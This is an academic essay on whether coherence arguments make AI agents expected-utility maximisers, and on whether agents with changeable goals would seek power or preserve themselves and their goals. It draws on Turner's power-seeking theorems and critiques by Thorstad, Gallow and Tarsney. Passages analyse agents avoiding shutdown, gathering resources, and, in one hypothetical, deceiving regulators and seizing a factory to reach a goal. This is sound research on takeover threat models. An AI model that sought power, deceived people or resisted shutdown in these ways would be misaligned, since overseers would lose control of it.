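If she refuses everything, she keeps A and her money. But she knows that she would accept C at the end, because she prefers it to A. When the dean offers B, she is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. So when he asks for $20, she is choosing between B and paying to keep A. She would rather have A and be $20 poorer than have B, so she pays. A longer series of offers could cost her over $1,000,000, as long as small changes in her wealth don't affect her preferences.

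This is a good argument against cyclic preferences, at least for an agent that meets a dean like this one. Researchers can look for such cycles in a language model by asking it to compare options two at a time. But an agent can violate transitivity without having a cycle. Suppose someone cares only about the taste of her coffee. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent between them. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. Gustafsson has a money pump against this as well, but it assumes that her preferences are complete, so completeness matters to the whole argument.

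### Preferences with gaps

An agent that works out its goals over time may well have gaps in its preferences, because it hasn't yet needed to compare everything. Suppose the agent with no preference between the Fabergé egg and its wedding album would still have none if either came with an extra $20. It has the egg and $10. A collector offers the album in exchange for both, then offers to return the egg, but not the $10, in exchange for the album.

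The agent prefers the egg with the $10 (A) to the egg alone (A−), but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. It therefore has no objection to swapping A for B, or B for A−. If it makes both swaps, it ends up with the same egg and $10 less.

The agent doesn't have to make both swaps, though. The academic's preferences required her to keep trading, but this agent can refuse either swap without going against any preference. If it keeps the album, it hasn't ended up with anything it likes less than what it had.

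Thornley suggests a rule to make sure the agent stops in time. The agent must never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up the egg and $10, it can't accept the egg alone, so it keeps the album.

The rule also never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming, and can predict its own choices. Suppose the rule did force the agent to take D when it preferred E. The rule must have excluded E because the agent preferred something it had turned down, such as A, to E. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to D. Everything still available is then worse than A, and an agent that saw this coming wouldn't have turned A down.

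Gustafsson thinks that following a rule like this would be a sunk-cost mistake. When the collector offers the egg alone, the agent can no longer have both the egg and the $10, so that lost option shouldn't affect its choice. In his view, the agent's mistake was to give up that option in the first place, because doing so risked a loss and couldn't lead to anything the agent preferred. So a rational agent with gaps should refuse the album.

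But Gustafsson also has a pump against cautious agents. This time the agent has the egg and $20. The collector makes up to four offers and stops when the agent accepts one:

1. The egg and $10
2. The egg alone
3. The album and $10
4. The album alone

If the agent refuses all four offers, it keeps the egg and $20. But it knows that it might accept the last offer, the album alone, since it has no preference between that and what it has. Refusing the album and $10 would therefore be incautious, because the agent might lose the $10 and couldn't gain anything it prefers. So it would accept the album and $10 if it got that far. Before that, it might accept the egg alone, because it has no preference between the egg and the album with $10. That makes it incautious to refuse the collector's opening offer of the egg and $10. So the agent accepts that offer and loses $10 for nothing.

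An agent that followed Thornley's rule would not lose out. If it refused the egg and $10, it couldn't then accept the egg alone. If it also refused the album and $10, it couldn't accept the album alone, so it would keep the egg and $20.

The dispute is therefore about whether an agent can rationally let an option it no longer has affect what it does next. Gustafsson may be right that this is irrational. But the coherence argument is supposed to predict how capable AI agents will behave, and an agent that has a good memory and follows Thornley's rule keeps its money. It is hard to see why a capable agent would abandon the rule just because following it could be criticized as caring about sunk costs.

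*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) proves a more general result: an agent that follows two rules never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even if it has gaps in its preferences and is uncertain about what will happen. First, the agent compares plans for a whole series of choices and rules out any plan that is worse than another available one. Second, when several plans remain, it avoids any that it would have ruled out earlier.

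An agent with gaps in its preferences still isn't free to choose just any option. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of two sealed boxes will hold the egg and which will hold the album, then tapes a dollar to the left-hand box. However the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the two boxes, even counting the dollar. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that it still isn't free to take the right-hand box, because both boxes give it the same chance of the egg and the same chance of the album, and the left-hand box also gives it a dollar.

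### Would the gaps close anyway?

Thornley's critics have replied that an agent following his rule would appear to have complete preferences. If it swaps the egg and $10 for the album and then refuses the egg alone, an onlooker might conclude that it prefers the album. After enough trades like this, the agent might seem to have ranked everything.

But the refusal only shows what the agent does after turning down the egg and $10. If its first choice were between the egg and the album, it might take either. Petersen makes a similar point about a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat the hay, but it didn't necessarily prefer hay. Petersen also proves that some gaps remain however many choices an agent faces. Options it hadn't thought of can close some of them, but only up to a limit.

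A different reply uses the Complete Class Theorem. A policy is dominated if another policy would do better in some circumstances and worse in none. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all possible circumstances. This looks much more like what the coherence argument needs, but Thornley points out that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

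One critic offered to supply the missing assumptions. He would pump money out of anyone with cyclic preferences, and if an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him do this. Thornley answered that exploiting cyclic preferences doesn't establish that preferences must be transitive, and that his own rule blocks the swaps. The critic then compared Thornley's agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it doesn't want anything.

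That comparison seems unfair. Another participant described an agent that wants more apples and more bananas, but has no preference between a basket with more apples and one with more bananas. The agent also follows Thornley's rule. It could be very good at getting fruit, and it isn't obvious how an expected utility maximiser would beat it.

Agents can also lose out by turning down things they would like, which is the problem that Wentworth and Lorell (2023) raise in *Why Not Subagents?*. Their example is a pizza that John and David have to share. The numbers are utilities:

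| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David switch to a different pizza only if both prefer it. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose that on half their evenings John and David start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. If they keep vetoing the swaps, John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they agree to accept both swaps, they have anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises John's average to 2 and David's to 2.5.

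This wouldn't work for David if they nearly always started with anchovy. In that case, Wentworth and Lorell have the pair decide at random whether each will give up his veto, with the chances set so that they eat anchovy as often as before but sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps have a reason to commit to trades that close them, and will end up as utility maximisers.

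Thornley replies that John and David lose out because they veto trades without looking ahead. If they knew what offers were coming, they could plan to accept both swaps, and wouldn't need to decide how anchovy compares with pepperoni on every other occasion. If they couldn't look ahead, they wouldn't know they were missing anything, so they would have no reason to sign a contract.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for people to be far-sighted when they sign contracts and short-sighted when they trade, but note that a designer or a training process might supply the foresight that an agent lacks. This seems the most realistic way for an AI agent to lose its gaps. If the gaps cost a company money, the company may train them away even if the agent would not have removed them itself. Thornley, who hopes to use gaps to design agents that accept being shut down, agrees that training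 might prevent this, and denies only that the agent's own wish to avoid losses would.

### Coherent about what?

Even if an agent became perfectly coherent, we could infer very little from that alone about what it would do, as with Shah's twitching robot. Some utility function fits even the behavior of an agent that falls for a money pump. If an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back, it may have wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three.

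Gustafsson blocks this move by limiting how finely we may describe outcomes. He treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. This is reasonable, but it means we must decide what an agent may rationally care about before we can say whether it is coherent. The coherence argument was attractive partly because it seemed not to require this decision.

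The blog post *Against Instrumental Convergence* argues that a utility function constructed from an agent's behaviour is just another way of writing down how the agent makes decisions. The function is as complicated as the agent, so we can't use it to draw any simple conclusions about what the agent will do.

Wentworth has also proved a toy coherence theorem that avoids the problem by letting the agent care only about the final state of the world. Imagine a robot that can move between a kitchen, a study and a hall at every step, but always stays in the room where it starts. If it starts in the kitchen, staying there is the best policy only if the kitchen is at least as good a final room as the other two. The same is true of the study and the hall, so the robot's policy can maximize a utility function over final rooms only if all three rooms have equal utility.

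But the theorem doesn't show that the robot loses anything. If the robot has preferential gaps between the three rooms, it may have no reason to move and nothing to regret.

### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to change?

Grace, who defended the coherence argument against Shah, has also asked why an incoherent agent would want to become coherent. The academic lost $60, but each swap was an improvement by her own preferences. Why should she change her preferences because she lost money, rather than be pleased about the three improvements?

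Grace describes an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It would be content to sell two apples for $1 each and then buy one back for $2, which leaves it with one fewer apple. It would be equally content to sell an apple for $2 and buy two for $1 each. By its own preferences, then, any number of apples is as good as any other. It could equally approve of becoming more coherent or less coherent. Grace observes that people seem to get more coherent over time, and wonders why.

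People's conflicting preferences probably aren't equally important to them. The academic probably minds losing $60 more than she would mind ranking the three contracts. But that depends on what she cares about, and someone who enjoyed the swapping might think of the dean's fees as money spent on a hobby.

For AI agents, a better answer is that other people will care about the losses. A company loses money when its trading agent pays for a series of trades that ends where it began, even if the agent doesn't mind. The philosopher Adam Bales takes this argument seriously because developers will work hard to make AI systems capable, and being easy to exploit looks like incompetence. But he doubts that developers will remove every exploitable preference.

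One reason is that successful institutions have them. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board, which decides by majority vote:

- Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y.
- Bob and Carol prefer plan Y to plan Z.
- Carol and Alice prefer plan Z to plan X.

The board has cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. Many companies still let their boards vote, presumably because nobody is exploiting them or because voting has other advantages. Democracies can also have cyclic preferences as one government replaces another.

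Like Bostrom, Bales points out that an exploitable agent loses nothing until somebody exploits it. That person would have to know the agent's preferences and control the things it wants to trade. People who want to cheat a perfectly coherent agent can still lie to it. Developers who make an agent coherent could have spent that effort on teaching it about finance instead, and choosing exactly like an expected utility maximiser takes an unmanageable amount of computation if the agent describes the world in much detail.

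There isn't even a proper money pump for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid an absurdly small risk of disaster, but it gets rid of the risk in return, so it isn't certain to end up worse off. Bales concludes that development will probably push AI systems towards rough coherence, mainly in situations where someone is likely to exploit them. That conclusion is more believable than the claim that they will become perfect maximisers, and it gives us much less reason to expect them to have a single goal.

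### Switching goals ten times

The people in these money pumps have odd preferences, but they don't change them. Gustafsson assumes this explicitly. He sees nothing irrational about revising preferences, but he thinks you can't defend cyclic preferences by saying that you could give them up to escape the pump.

A means-driven agent might change its goals often. Suppose a woman has a kiln and $1,000. Some mornings a supplier leaves clay outside her workshop, which makes her want to do pottery, and other mornings he leaves wool, which makes her want to weave. A dealer will swap a kiln for a loom, or the reverse, for $50. She is short-sighted, so she swaps whenever she has the wrong equipment for her current goal. After her goal has switched ten times, she has the kiln again and $500.

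Whether she thinks she has lost out depends on which goal she has at the time. Each swap was worth $50 to her on the morning she made it. When she wants to do pottery, she may regret all the swaps, since she could have had the kiln and $1,000. But if she used the loom each time she had it, she also has some rugs, and when she wants to weave, she may think they were well worth $500.

She has more clearly lost out if she always changed her mind before weaving a single row, because then she has nothing to show for the $500. The money would have been useful for both weaving and pottery, so the swaps left her worse off by both goals. This suggests that an agent whose goals change has clearly lost out if it ends up with something worse by every goal it had along the way. If the result is worse by some of its goals but not others, we need a further reason to trust one goal over another.

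A comparison that Gustafsson discusses makes even the clear loss look less irrational. The philosopher Brian Hedden likens an agent at different times to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. We don't usually blame this on the structure of either player's preferences. Gustafsson replies that the comparison fails for his money pumps because the agent wants the same thing at every stage, so its earlier and later selves don't disagree. But the woman wants different things on different mornings, so his reply doesn't apply to her.

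She would still presumably like to keep more of her $500. Different habits would leave her with different amounts after the same ten changes of goal:

| What she does | Swaps | What she has left |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps whenever her goal changes | 10 | Kiln and $500 |
| Refuses anything worse than what she has turned down | 1 | Loom and $950 |
| Never pays more than $100 for one swap | 10 | Kiln and $500 |
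| Never pays more than $150 for swaps in total | 3 | Loom and $850 |
| Plans ahead and buys a second-hand loom for $200 | 0 | Kiln, loom and $800 |

Remembering her past choices saves her money if she follows Thornley's rule. She gave up the kiln and $1,000, so under the rule she can't now accept the kiln and $900. But this leaves her with a loom on mornings when she would gladly pay $50 for the kiln. Thornley proves that his rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, but the proof assumes that those preferences stay the same, and hers change.

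A cap on losses, like the one Sarasvathy recommends to founders, works only if it applies to total losses. Each swap costs $50, so a limit of $100 per swap never stops her. She would stop if she limited her total spending to $150, but she has to remember what she has spent, and she may be stuck with the wrong equipment when she reaches the limit.

She needs some protection of this kind because she is easier to exploit than the academic. The dean had to find someone who already had cyclic preferences, whereas the dealer only needs to pay the supplier to leave wool on days when she has a kiln and clay on days when she has a loom. Anyone who controls the means of a short-sighted means-driven agent can influence its goals and then charge it for changing them.

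Planning ahead helps most. If the dealer takes a day to deliver and she knows that her goal will have changed by then, she has no reason to order the swap. If she can start weaving at once, she also has to care about what she will want on other mornings. Someone who cared only about today's weaving would pay $50 for the swap, even though she will want the kiln back tomorrow. But if she gives some weight to her later goals, she can spend $200 on a loom and keep the kiln. She can then keep changing her mind every morning without paying for swaps.

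## Does an agent that has not chosen its goal have reason to gather power?

The woman with the kiln bought a loom because she might wake up wanting to weave. Money, skills and friends would also help her pursue goals she might come to have, and they would help with far more goals than a loom would. An agent with no settled goal might therefore have a reason to gather power, and perhaps a better reason than an agent that knows exactly what it wants and needs only the means to achieve it.

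### What a menu is worth

The economics paper *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) studies choices between menus, which are sets of options from which a person will later pick one. If she knows what she will want, a menu is worth only as much as its best item, so a committed potter gains nothing from adding a loom to a workshop that has a kiln. The paper also allows for people who strictly prefer a workshop with both to a workshop with either one alone.

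Under certain conditions, we can describe such a person as uncertain about her future tastes. The value of a menu A, as Sadowski writes Kreps's formula, is:

V(A) = Σ π(s) × max u_s(x)

Here s is a taste she might have later, π(s) is its probability, and u_s(x) is how much she would value item x if she had that taste. The maximum is over the items in the menu A, and the sum is over the possible tastes. A menu is worth the expected value of whichever item she will like best.

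Suppose the woman is equally likely to want to do pottery or weaving each morning, and a day of whichever she wants is worth $40 to her, while a day of the other is worth nothing. A kiln alone is then worth ½ × 40 + ½ × 0 = $20 a day, and so is a loom alone, but the two together are worth $40 a day. Since a loom adds $20 a day, a second-hand one bought for $200 pays for itself in ten days.

Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, Kreps's theorem describes agents that meet its conditions and doesn't show that every agent will, but a forward-looking means-driven agent could easily meet them. Krishna and Sadowski's *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* extends the theory to people whose tastes stay uncertain and who have to decide how much to spend and save. Their extension fits a forward-looking agent even better, since it expects to keep choosing new goals.

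But the formula measures later outcomes by later tastes, so it applies only if the woman already cares about satisfying goals she doesn't have yet, and she might not. The woman who bought biscuits every evening and threw them away every morning would probably prefer a shop with no biscuits at the checkout. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) allows for people who sometimes prefer to limit their later choices in this way. An agent that expects to acquire a goal it now dislikes may have a reason to give up power.

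Means-driven agents pose a further difficulty because their means influence their goals, whereas in Kreps's formula, adding an item to the menu doesn't change the probabilities of the tastes. For example, a man who buys a boat may come to want to sail because he has it. If he would have been just as happy gardening, the boat has given him a new goal and the means to achieve it without making him better off.

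### Power as an average over possible goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power with almost the same formula. It models the world as a set of states, with actions that move an agent between them. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as a reward now, where γ is between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

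Let V*(s) be the most reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s and acts optimally. The power of s is, roughly, the average of V*(s) over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. The formula is very close to Kreps's, with the futures an agent can bring about as the menu and the reward functions as the tastes.

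In one of their small environments, the agent can go left, go right or shut down, and it can't undo its choice. Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. For a very patient agent, the three choices compare like this:

| Choice | What the agent can do afterwards | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Stay shut down | 1/2 |
| Go left | Stay in one state, or alternate between it and another | 7/12 |
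| Go right | Stay in either of two states, or move between them | 2/3 |

Shutdown scores 1/2, the average value of one random number, while going right scores 2/3, the average value of the larger of two.

Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power as the second for most reward functions. They also prove that if two actions lead to separate regions, and the futures in one region include a copy of those in the other, going to the larger region is optimal for most reward functions.

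"Most" here refers to all the ways of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. For any reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger region as favour the smaller one. This is because each version that favours the smaller region has a partner that favours the larger one, made by swapping the rewards in the smaller region with those of matching states in the larger.

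Turner and colleagues also prove that agents that care only about long-run average reward tend not to end up in any one permanent state, such as shutdown. In the small environment, shutdown is best only if it has a higher reward than each of the three other states in which the agent could stay, so with random rewards it is best less than a quarter of the time.

The option with more power isn't always better for most goals, though. Turner and colleagues describe an agent choosing between two routes. One gives access to three lasting outcomes and has a power of 3/4, while the other gives access to only two of those three and has a power of 2/3. But the more powerful route is a detour for most reward functions and is optimal only a third of the time.

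Two-thirds of agents with random fixed goals would therefore take the less powerful route, because they know they want something it leads to. A patient agent that had not yet chosen among the three outcomes would take the more powerful route, since 3/4 is more than 2/3. Probably the strongest reason to think that undecided agents will seek power is that they may need any of their options, while a fixed-goal agent has no use for most of them.

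### Agents that don't choose optimally

Real agents rarely find the best possible plan. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for many agents that don't. They call a way of making decisions retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

Suppose the video-game character Pac-Man can run into a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and its setting determines which of these outcomes is worth 10, which 5 and which 0. A maximiser dies under the two settings that make the ghost worth most and survives under the other four. Agents that don't maximise can also tend to survive. One that picks an outcome at random survives two times in three. One whose setting is a number from 1 to 6, and which dies only when the number is 1, survives under five of its six settings. The theorem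 doesn't cover an agent that runs into the ghost whatever its setting.

Suppose we can change each setting that leads to A in n ways that lead to B, and all the new settings differ from one another. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. When B contains the outcomes that require power, most settings produce an agent that seeks power.

This theorem applies to a means-driven agent only if changing the agent's settings can redirect it towards outcomes that require more power. The carpenter with leftover oak is retargetable among the things she can make today, since a differently shaped piece of wood might have led her to make a table instead of a rocking horse. A piece of wood might also lead her to spend a year earning the money for a sawmill, but only if she is forward-looking, because a short-sighted carpenter doesn't consider what she could make only with a sawmill.

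Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. A driver with a random destination will probably need a full tank, but one who turns into whichever street looks pleasant can set off with whatever petrol she has.

Whether changing the rewards can redirect an agent also depends on how capable the agent is. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past deadly traps to leave the first room. One early learning algorithm, DQN, never found the way out, so no choice of rewards could make it seek the treasure outside that room. Algorithms that explore better are easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that being easy to redirect is often what makes an algorithm impressive, and if so, more capable agents will fit their theorem better. They are less worried about agents that we can redirect only from one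 immediate action to another, but such agents are also less useful.

### Options as the goal

An agent can also aim to keep its options open. One measure of this is called empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe a certain number of steps later. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can reach in that many steps. If it can reach eight, its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and doubling the number of reachable observations adds one bit.

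An agent that maximises empowerment would gather options even if it never used them. But empowerment is its final goal, and that goal is fixed in all three senses, so it isn't an agent without a goal. It values options for their own sake, rather than as a way to prepare for a goal it has yet to choose.

Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment doesn't always capture control over the future. Suppose a traveller will have lunch in one town and dinner in another, and each town has two restaurants. If she can combine either lunch with either dinner, she has four possible days. If her choice of lunch determines where she has dinner, she has only two. Her empowerment before she sets out is the same in both cases, because she can still reach either restaurant for each meal. She has more power in the first case by Turner and colleagues' own measure.

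### How much are extra options worth?

Suppose an agent will do one project next month, and its tools will determine which projects are possible. Each project will turn out to have a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the values are independent. The agent will pick the best project.

If there are n projects, the probability that all of them have values below x is xⁿ. The average value of the best one is therefore:

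∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

One option is worth 0.5 on average and three are worth 0.75, a gain of 0.25. Ten are worth 0.909 and eleven are worth 0.917, a gain of less than 0.01.

Now suppose that gaining extra options means giving up some value. A fixed-goal agent already knows how much it values each project, so it does this only if a new project beats its present best by more than the value it gives up. A forward-looking agent doesn't know the projects' values yet, but it knows their averages. A short-sighted agent doesn't consider next month.

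| New options | Price | Fixed-goal agents that pay | Forward-looking agents that pay | Short-sighted agents that pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 3 | 0.2 | 47% | All | None |
| From 1 to 3 | 0.3 | 38% | None | None |
| From 10 to 11 | 0.005 | 9% | All | None |
| From 10 to 11 | 0.01 | 8% | None | None |

The percentages assume that the fixed-goal agents' goals are random. Those agents' behaviour is hard to predict without knowing what they want, whereas the forward-looking agents all expect the same benefit and make the same choice. The forward-looking agents value a second and third option highly, but further options soon add little. An agent that cared half as much about its later goals as about what it had to give up would give up as much as 0.125 to go from one option to three.

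These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the new projects are nearly the same as the old ones, they add almost nothing, however many there are. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that larger menus also have drawbacks, since they take longer to choose from and people with smaller menus may resent them. An agent that limits how much it will risk losing, as Sarasvathy's founders do, might refuse a good option because it would exceed that limit.

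The assumption that no project can be worth more than 1 matters most. Suppose instead that each project has a 1% chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worthless. Then n options are worth 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ). The first adds 1 and the eleventh still adds 0.90. An agent that expects a fairly ordinary project to satisfy it will soon stop gathering options, but one looking for a rare, very valuable project may keep going for a long time.

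### Whose uncertainty is it?

The case against starts with Turner and colleagues' definition of power, which averages over possible reward functions. They introduce this average partly to represent "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". Each agent in their theory has a definite reward function and optimises it, so the uncertainty can belong entirely to the observer. A waiter may not know whether a customer will order tea or coffee, but that gives a customer who always drinks tea no reason to pay extra to go to a café that also serves coffee. Tarsney likewise assumes that his agents are certain their utilities will never change.

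A forward-looking agent that is undecided about its goal can use the average to represent its uncertainty. But it should then use its own expectations about what it will want, which may be nothing like a shuffled list of rewards. The woman with the kiln expects to want to make pots or rugs, so she has a reason to buy a loom but not a shipyard.

Thorstad's related objection, which he calls "motivational inertness", is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he isn't likely to have had the swapped values. If he could also blackmail or murder her, there would be many more shuffled versions of him who are criminals, but he wouldn't be much more likely to be one.

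This seems right about people with settled values. One reply is that developers do retarget AI agents by training them with different rewards. But they don't shuffle rewards at random, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good ones. The objection is weaker against an undecided agent, because the goals it might acquire do affect its present choices. Even so, a decent person who is unsure what to do with her life doesn't buy a gun in case she decides to become a robber. Only goals that an agent thinks it might have, and would be content to have, give it this reason to gather power.

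### Dreamland

In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state in the small environment with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep or does something similar. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of both the left and right rooms. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that going to Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions. If agents would go there, we could solve the problem by teaching them about Dreamland. If they would instead see that many of Dreamland's states are much alike, we can't predict what they will do by counting states, as the argument that they will avoid shutdown does.

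In Kreps's formula, the value of a set of options depends on how much the agent expects them to differ in value, not on how many there are. Suppose Dreamland has 99 states. If their values are independent, Dreamland is worth 99/100 = 0.99 on average, and an undecided agent chooses it over the right-hand room, which is worth 0.67. If the agent expects all 99 to be equally good or bad, Dreamland is worth only 0.5, the same as shutdown, and the agent goes right. So an undecided agent can avoid both shutdown and Dreamland without contradiction. But Thorstad's main point still stands, since we can't predict the agent's choice without knowing something about what it expects to value.

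Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting". Their theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe requires agents that seek enough power to disempower humanity. An agent could put itself in the best position to save the whales or drink green tea without seeking that much power. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The objection succeeds against the argument for catastrophe, but it leaves room for the more modest claim that an undecided agent has a reason to gather some power while it has few options and more are easy to gain.

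### Are more choices the same as more power?

Gallow tests the convergence thesis on Sia, his imaginary superintelligence with random desires. He finds that in a single decision between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three acts, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one. He finds only three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later.

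He illustrates the last of these with a game in which Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. The game ends when she takes a prize. If there are ten prizes and her desires are random, today's is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will probably wait. An undecided agent would wait too, because in the earlier example's units, today's prize is worth 0.5 on average and the best of the other nine is worth 0.9.

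But having more choices isn't the same as having more power in the ordinary sense. In another of Gallow's games, Sia can stop safely or play Russian roulette, and if she survives, she gets the same choice again. Sia will probably play, because there are many ways to continue and only one way to stop now. Gallow also doubts that getting rid of people would give her more choices, since many of the decisions we face come from other people.

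The roulette result depends on assuming that Sia can care about exactly when she stops. If all the safe endings are equally good, playing on only adds a chance of being shot. A forward-looking agent that expects to have to be alive to achieve its later goals would stop at once. Still, Gallow is right that we have to know what an agent might care about before we can count its options, as Dreamland also shows.

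### When power is worth having for any goal

Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis against Gallow and Thorstad. He describes an agent's position by the lotteries the agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that a second does, plus others, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as more money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

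Most real choices involve giving up some lotteries to get others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them in a way that predicts what random agents will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two abilities:

- Veto: it can rule out one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely.
- Boost: it can raise one outcome's probability to 25%, and the other nine then have a probability of about 8.3% each.

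An easy-to-please agent, which values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, prefers the veto because it guarantees a value of 1, while the boost is worth only 0.92. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, prefers the boost, which is worth 0.25 to it, compared with 0.11 for the veto. An agent that doesn't know which kind of goal it will have can't choose between the two abilities by asking which is more powerful, and needs at least a rough idea of how hard to please it will be.

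The agent wouldn't have this problem if it could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For every expected utility maximiser, absolute power is at least as good as any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore finds the convergence thesis more informative about agents that could get such power than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and pursuing power is risky.

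The same is true of undecided agents, but how much risk they should accept depends on what they already have. Suppose an agent can gamble on a position worth 1 and gets 0 if it fails. If it has three options, the best of which is worth 0.75 on average, it should gamble only if the chance of failure is below 25%. If it has ten, the limit is about 9%. An agent with plenty of good options has much less to gain from taking over the world, unless it is looking for something so rare that ten options are hardly better than one.

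### Choosing a hard goal midway

So far, the argument has been that power is useful for most goals an agent might choose. Turner has since distinguished this claim about goals from a claim about plans, namely that most plans that achieve a given hard goal involve gathering power or doing something else dangerous.

The second claim can apply even to an agent that had no reason to gather power before it chose its goal. Suppose an AI agent with access to a laboratory looks over the equipment and decides to develop a vaccine. It now needs money, staff and somewhere to run trials, whether or not most of the other goals it could have chosen would have required them.

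Some AI safety researchers conclude that the danger is in the task itself. Turner disagrees, because the agent still has to select a plan. Suppose the best honest plan for the vaccine has a 60% chance of success, and a plan that involves deceiving regulators and seizing a rival's factory has an 80% chance. That difference is a fact about the world, but whether the agent accepts the lower chance depends on what else it cares about and how it searches for plans. An agent that dislikes lying might never consider the second plan.

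Means-driven agents have some protection here, since they pick goals that their means can reach. A potter with one kiln, for example, doesn't set out to cure a disease. But this protection weakens as agents become more capable. An agent that can earn money and hire people can reach a great many hard goals with its present means, and a ten-year project may seem as feasible to it as one that takes an afternoon.

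A short-sighted agent could even accumulate power from one project to the next without planning to. When the vaccine is finished, it may still control a laboratory, a factory and a large bank account. It has no reason to keep them, just as the short-sighted carpenter had no reason to keep her lathe, so it might hand them over if asked. But if nobody asks, it will still have them when it chooses its next goal.

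## Would an agent with changeable goals protect itself and those goals?

The AI agent with the laboratory will finish its vaccine only if it keeps running and keeps its goal of making one. Bostrom thinks almost any agent with a goal for the future has a reason to ensure both. For software, he considers keeping the goal more basic than continuing to run, since any copy with the same goal will do the same work.

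### Is it irrational to let a goal go?

Bostrom argues that an agent has reason to keep its goal because its future self will then continue to work toward it. This applies only to final goals, since an agent will swap one instrumental goal for a better one. He also allows for exceptions, such as someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

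Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that means-rationality (taking suitable means to an end) doesn't require agents to keep their goals. They set aside ends-rationality (choosing ends for good reasons) because people who expect agents to protect their goals usually also think that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, however unreasonable.

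One of their examples, slightly simplified, is Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She doesn't press it. The argument that she has done nothing irrational goes like this:

1. Means-rationality requires Marian to take the necessary means to the goals she has.
2. On the first day she wants a blue wall, and she paints.
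3. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so means-rationality doesn't require her to paint.
4. So there is no day on which she fails to take the means to a goal she has.

Southan and colleagues consider the "delay objection", which is that Marian went wrong on the first day by leaving the button alone. They answer that an agent can be means-rational even if it sets itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes. The wall stays half white, but by then Marian no longer has the goal of a blue wall.

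A critic in the online discussion of the paper replied that this confuses failing to achieve a goal with failing to take the means to it. When Marian decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one without pressing it. So she is failing to take a necessary means to a goal she has at that moment, whatever happens later.

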